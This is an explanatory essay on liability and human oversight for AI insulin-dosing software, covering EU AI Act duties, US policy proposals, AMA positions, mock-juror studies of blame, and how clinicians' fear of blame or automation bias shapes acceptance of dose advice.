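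Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly binds the developer, which the Act calls the provider. Under Article 26, a hospital that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The developer must make it possible for the nurse who confirms a dose to be aware of automation bias. This is a much easier standard to meet than requiring the nurse to be free of the bias, which neither article does.

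Under the original Act, these rules would apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to August 2, 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. With either date, a hospital that buys dosing software in December 2026 can't yet assume the software was designed to meet Article 14.

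Article 14 will also not cover some dosing software, because the Act's preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. RL-DITR would be covered, but the São Paulo calculator probably would not be, even though a tired nurse can rely too much on either.

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* explains that data-protection law gives Europeans a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated processing. Under official guidance, human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the "authority and competence to change the decision", who should consider all the relevant data. A nurse who confirms 7 units of insulin without knowing whether lunch has arrived arguably does not meet this standard. With automatic dosing, no such person reviews each dose, so it would have to rely on one of the law's exceptions, such as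 the patient's explicit consent.

### The November 2026 roadmap

US health policy is moving toward more autonomy for software. In November 2026 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which runs the main public insurance programs, published an eight-page roadmap for clinical AI. The roadmap calls for a "better than today" standard of safety and effectiveness, according to *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026). It would begin with lower-risk uses, allow more autonomy where the evidence supports it, and replace differing state rules with national standards. It doesn't require anyone to adopt AI.

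According to the roadmap, regulators should weigh risks such as invented answers and biased algorithms against the delays, uneven quality and avoidable errors of current care. People who favor following the software by default make much the same argument, which is fair for insulin because many wards still rely on the sliding scale.

It is hard to choose which current care to compare a program with. A program could easily do better than a surgical ward that uses only correction doses, yet no better than senior endocrinologists. It could also improve average glucose while introducing a rare error that staff seldom made, such as a 16-unit lunch dose calculated from a weight in pounds. That program would pass a standard based on averages but might fail one that also counted severe hypoglycemia, though testing for that would take far more patients than most insulin trials have enrolled.

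The roadmap also proposes paying for AI based on patient outcomes in areas such as managing chronic disease. This payment model suits an app that adjusts insulin at home for months better than an infusion program used for two days. But if the software's maker earns money when glucose improves, someone other than the maker should measure hypoglycemia.

### Who may hold a license, and who should pay

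Some state legislators have considered going further by licensing companies to provide care through AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill for this from the Cicero Institute, a policy group. In the bill's most autonomous category, AI could diagnose and prescribe without a human supervising each case. A company would first get a two-year provisional license, and could keep practicing if its AI performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state didn't decide on the application within 90 days, the company would automatically receive the provisional license based on its own sworn statement. Idaho and Iowa considered earlier versions in 2026, but neither passed one.

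The AMA's policy, set out in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, is that AI cannot hold a physician's license. *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor* distinguishes a tool that supports care from the practice of medicine. The bill does have one advantage for patients, because it recognizes a provider–patient relationship between the company and a patient who relies on its service. A company that set an insulin dose would therefore find it harder to blame a doctor who had barely seen the dose.

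The AMA wants to shift some liability for clinical AI away from physicians. Its October 2026 framework gives physicians, developers and health organizations distinct responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The framework also targets indemnification clauses, which make one party cover another's legal costs (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. It says hospitals and insurers that require a particular product should be responsible for the harm it causes.

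The AMA's best argument is that a program may give plausible advice based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may have no way to verify that information. This is persuasive for a missing kidney result, but less so for a recorded weight of 176 kg when the patient is plainly not that heavy. The AMA's two positions are also in some tension. If a physician's judgment is so important that no machine may hold a license, the physician should sometimes be held responsible for approving a bad dose.

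Whether the proposed protection applies depends on what "as intended" means. If the instructions for an advisory system tell the clinician to check every dose, a doctor who confirms 16 units without checking has not used it as intended. The protection would then not cover cases that involve automation bias.

Contracts can already shield developers from liability. Bettelheim describes an Alabama lawsuit over a patient's death after the use of a heart-screening tool. The developer was not held liable because its license agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A "confirm" button could protect the maker of an insulin program in the same way, even if it rarely stops a bad dose. But Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do.

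### The four cases in court

To win a negligence claim, a patient generally has to show that someone fell below the standard of competent care and that this caused the injury. The table applies that test to the 80 kg patient with an advised dose of 7 units.

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right** | Harm is unlikely. If the patient is injured anyway, the clinician can defend the dose. | The nurse gives 3 units and glucose stays high. A later infection is hard to trace to one small dose. |
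| **Advice wrong** | The patient doesn't eat and develops severe hypoglycemia. The court asks whether a competent nurse would have noticed the untouched tray. | The nurse gives 2 units. The patient is unharmed and has no claim. |

Following wrong advice carries the greatest legal and medical risk because the injury comes quickly and is easy to connect to the dose. A wrongly reduced dose leaves less evidence, so the law may discourage giving too much insulin more effectively than giving too little.

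Jurors may not apply the legal test as a lawyer would. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with a representative sample of 2,000 US adults. Each participant read one of four scenarios in which an AI system recommended standard or nonstandard care, the physician accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed. When the system recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice more favorably than those who rejected it. When it recommended nonstandard care, physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar advantage.

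The scenarios varied whether the advice was standard, which is different from whether it was right. They only loosely match the four cases in the table, two of which usually involve no serious harm. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) is closer to the case in which a clinician overrides good advice. Mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. They sided with the patient more often if an AI system had detected the abnormality than if the system had missed it too.

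Both experiments suggest that agreeing with the software gives a clinician some protection against liability and that disagreeing can increase the risk. But the results are better evidence of what clinicians have reason to fear than of how a trial about insulin would end, because participants read a short scenario alone, without hearing expert witnesses, receiving a judge's instructions or deliberating with other jurors. The results also apply less directly in England, where a judge rather than a jury decides claims of this kind.

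### Fear of blame and the second-best dose

A clinician who expects more blame for overriding the software than for following it may give a dose they think is slightly worse. This differs from automation bias because the clinician has checked the advice and disagrees with it.

Suppose a nurse thinks the advised dose has a 3% chance of harming the patient and a smaller dose has a 2% chance. If harm follows, the nurse expects a 20% chance of blame after following the software and a 40% chance after overriding it. The nurse's own risk of being blamed for harm is then

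Following: 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.6%

Overriding: 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.8%

The nurse is less likely to be blamed if she follows the software, even though the patient's risk of harm is then 1.5 times as high, because a nurse who overrides it is twice as likely to be blamed if harm occurs. In general, a nurse who fears blame has reason to follow the software whenever overriding it multiplies the chance of being blamed for harm by more than following it multiplies the risk of harm.

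Patients may add to the pressure on clinicians to follow the AI. In one British project, a panel of patients considered six imagined consultations involving AI. The panel thought a clinician would be blamed for a bad outcome whether they had followed or rejected the AI's suggestion, but particularly if they had rejected it. Panel members were also less confident in a clinician who disagreed with the AI.

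The standard in ordinary negligence law is still what a competent clinician would do. If lunch is cancelled, giving all 7 units might carry a 60% risk of harm instead of 3%. A nurse who knew about the cancellation would get little legal protection from having followed the software, because any competent nurse would have withheld the mealtime insulin. Fear of blame therefore matters mainly in close decisions. In many of those, a non-specialist who disagrees with the program by a unit or two should probably follow it anyway.

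With insulin, clinicians also fear being blamed for dangerously low blood sugar, which may be one reason most overrides at Vanderbilt lowered the dose. The override counts can't show how often other nurses disagreed with a dose and kept quiet.

The reply is weaker for junior staff. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes a hypothetical case in which a junior doctor in a busy emergency department uses a new AI system for chest pain. The system gives a 76% likelihood to one diagnosis, which fits the patient's symptoms, and the doctor treats it. But the patient has a rarer condition that makes the treatment dangerous. Under the usual principles, the doctor is negligent if an emergency specialist would have made the right decision. Yet the hospital told the doctor to use and trust the system, and overruling it may feel like overruling a senior colleague. The paper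 argues that clinicians in this position will predictably rely too much on the software, and that most are not negligent when they do.

In *Assessing the Utility, Impact, and Adoption Challenges of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Prescription*, Yoon, Goh and colleagues (2024) held four focus groups with thirteen endocrinologists at Singapore General Hospital. The doctors had spent at least four weeks with a tool that recommends classes of drugs for type 2 diabetes but doesn't calculate insulin doses. They raised similar worries about over-reliance and about who would be accountable for a bad result. One consultant said that even if the algorithm's decision was sound, the doctor would still be accountable for whatever happened to the patient.

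This concern made some of them reluctant to use the tool, rather than inclined to follow it for protection. Others thought the tool could protect them from negligence by flagging abnormal results that a busy doctor might overlook. One described responding to a disagreement with the tool by looking for details of the patient's history that it lacked, and then explaining the decision. These specialists trusted their own judgment, and a new nurse on a surgical ward might well react differently. Five of the 18 doctors invited had also declined to take part.

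Yoon and colleagues want clear rules on liability and on documenting AI recommendations. Good records would help a nurse who withheld insulin because the patient wasn't eating, but they would also make every disagreement with the software easy for a lawyer to find. If a court or employer ignores the reason for a disagreement, documentation will encourage nurses to follow advice they doubt.

### Compensation without proof of fault

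An injured patient may not know whom to sue. If a tube feed stopped and the program kept recommending insulin, the nurse may have failed to enter the change, the hospital may have failed to connect the feeding pump to the program, and the developer may have provided no field for recording the change. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School told Medical Brief that the parties may blame one another and that their contracts may already have reallocated the liability. He also said patients may struggle to get information about how a product works or to prove that it caused the injury. His co-author Michelle Mello of Stanford thinks the courts are well equipped to resolve the legal issues.

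New Zealand avoids much of this dispute. Since 2005 its public scheme has compensated patients for unexpected injuries from treatment without requiring them to prove a medical error, but they can't sue for damages. A patient with severe hypoglycemia would need to show that the injury was not an ordinary consequence of treatment. The nurse would have less reason to hide a mistake or to follow the software for legal protection. The drawbacks are higher total costs and possibly a weaker incentive to prevent errors, so the hospital would need another reason to connect its feeding pumps.

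### Whether a duty of oversight changes anything

Careful and careless clinicians can accept the software's recommendations equally often, so the acceptance rates of 98% or more in LOGIC-2 and the iNCDSS trial do not prove that human oversight is a formality. For the same reason, a law could improve clinicians' checking without changing the acceptance rate much.

Suppose nurses receive 20,000 recommendations, of which 20 are bad, and needlessly override 2% of the good ones. Compare their results before and after a law makes them check more carefully:

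| | Bad doses caught | All overrides | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 4 of 20 | about 404 | 97.98% |
| After the law | 12 of 20 | about 412 | 97.94% |

The law triples the number of bad doses caught but hardly changes the acceptance rate, so an inspector who saw only that rate would conclude that the law had no effect. If the extra care took 30 seconds per dose, it would take about 167 hours of nursing time in total, or 21 hours for each additional bad dose caught. That could be worthwhile if the bad doses were likely to cause comas, but not if most were half a unit too high.

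If the law requires only human confirmation, a nurse could still catch only 4 of 20 errors and be responsible for the other 16. To protect patients, regulators would need to ask for evidence that clinicians catch errors. A developer could provide this evidence before sale by planting wrong doses in a usability test. After sale, a hospital could look for it in its logs, which Article 26 would require it to keep for at least six months.

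The requirement that overseers have real authority may be more useful than the requirement that they be aware of automation bias. A hospital that forbids nurses to stop insulin without a doctor's order, even when a tube feed has stopped, would have to change that policy if it took Article 26 seriously.
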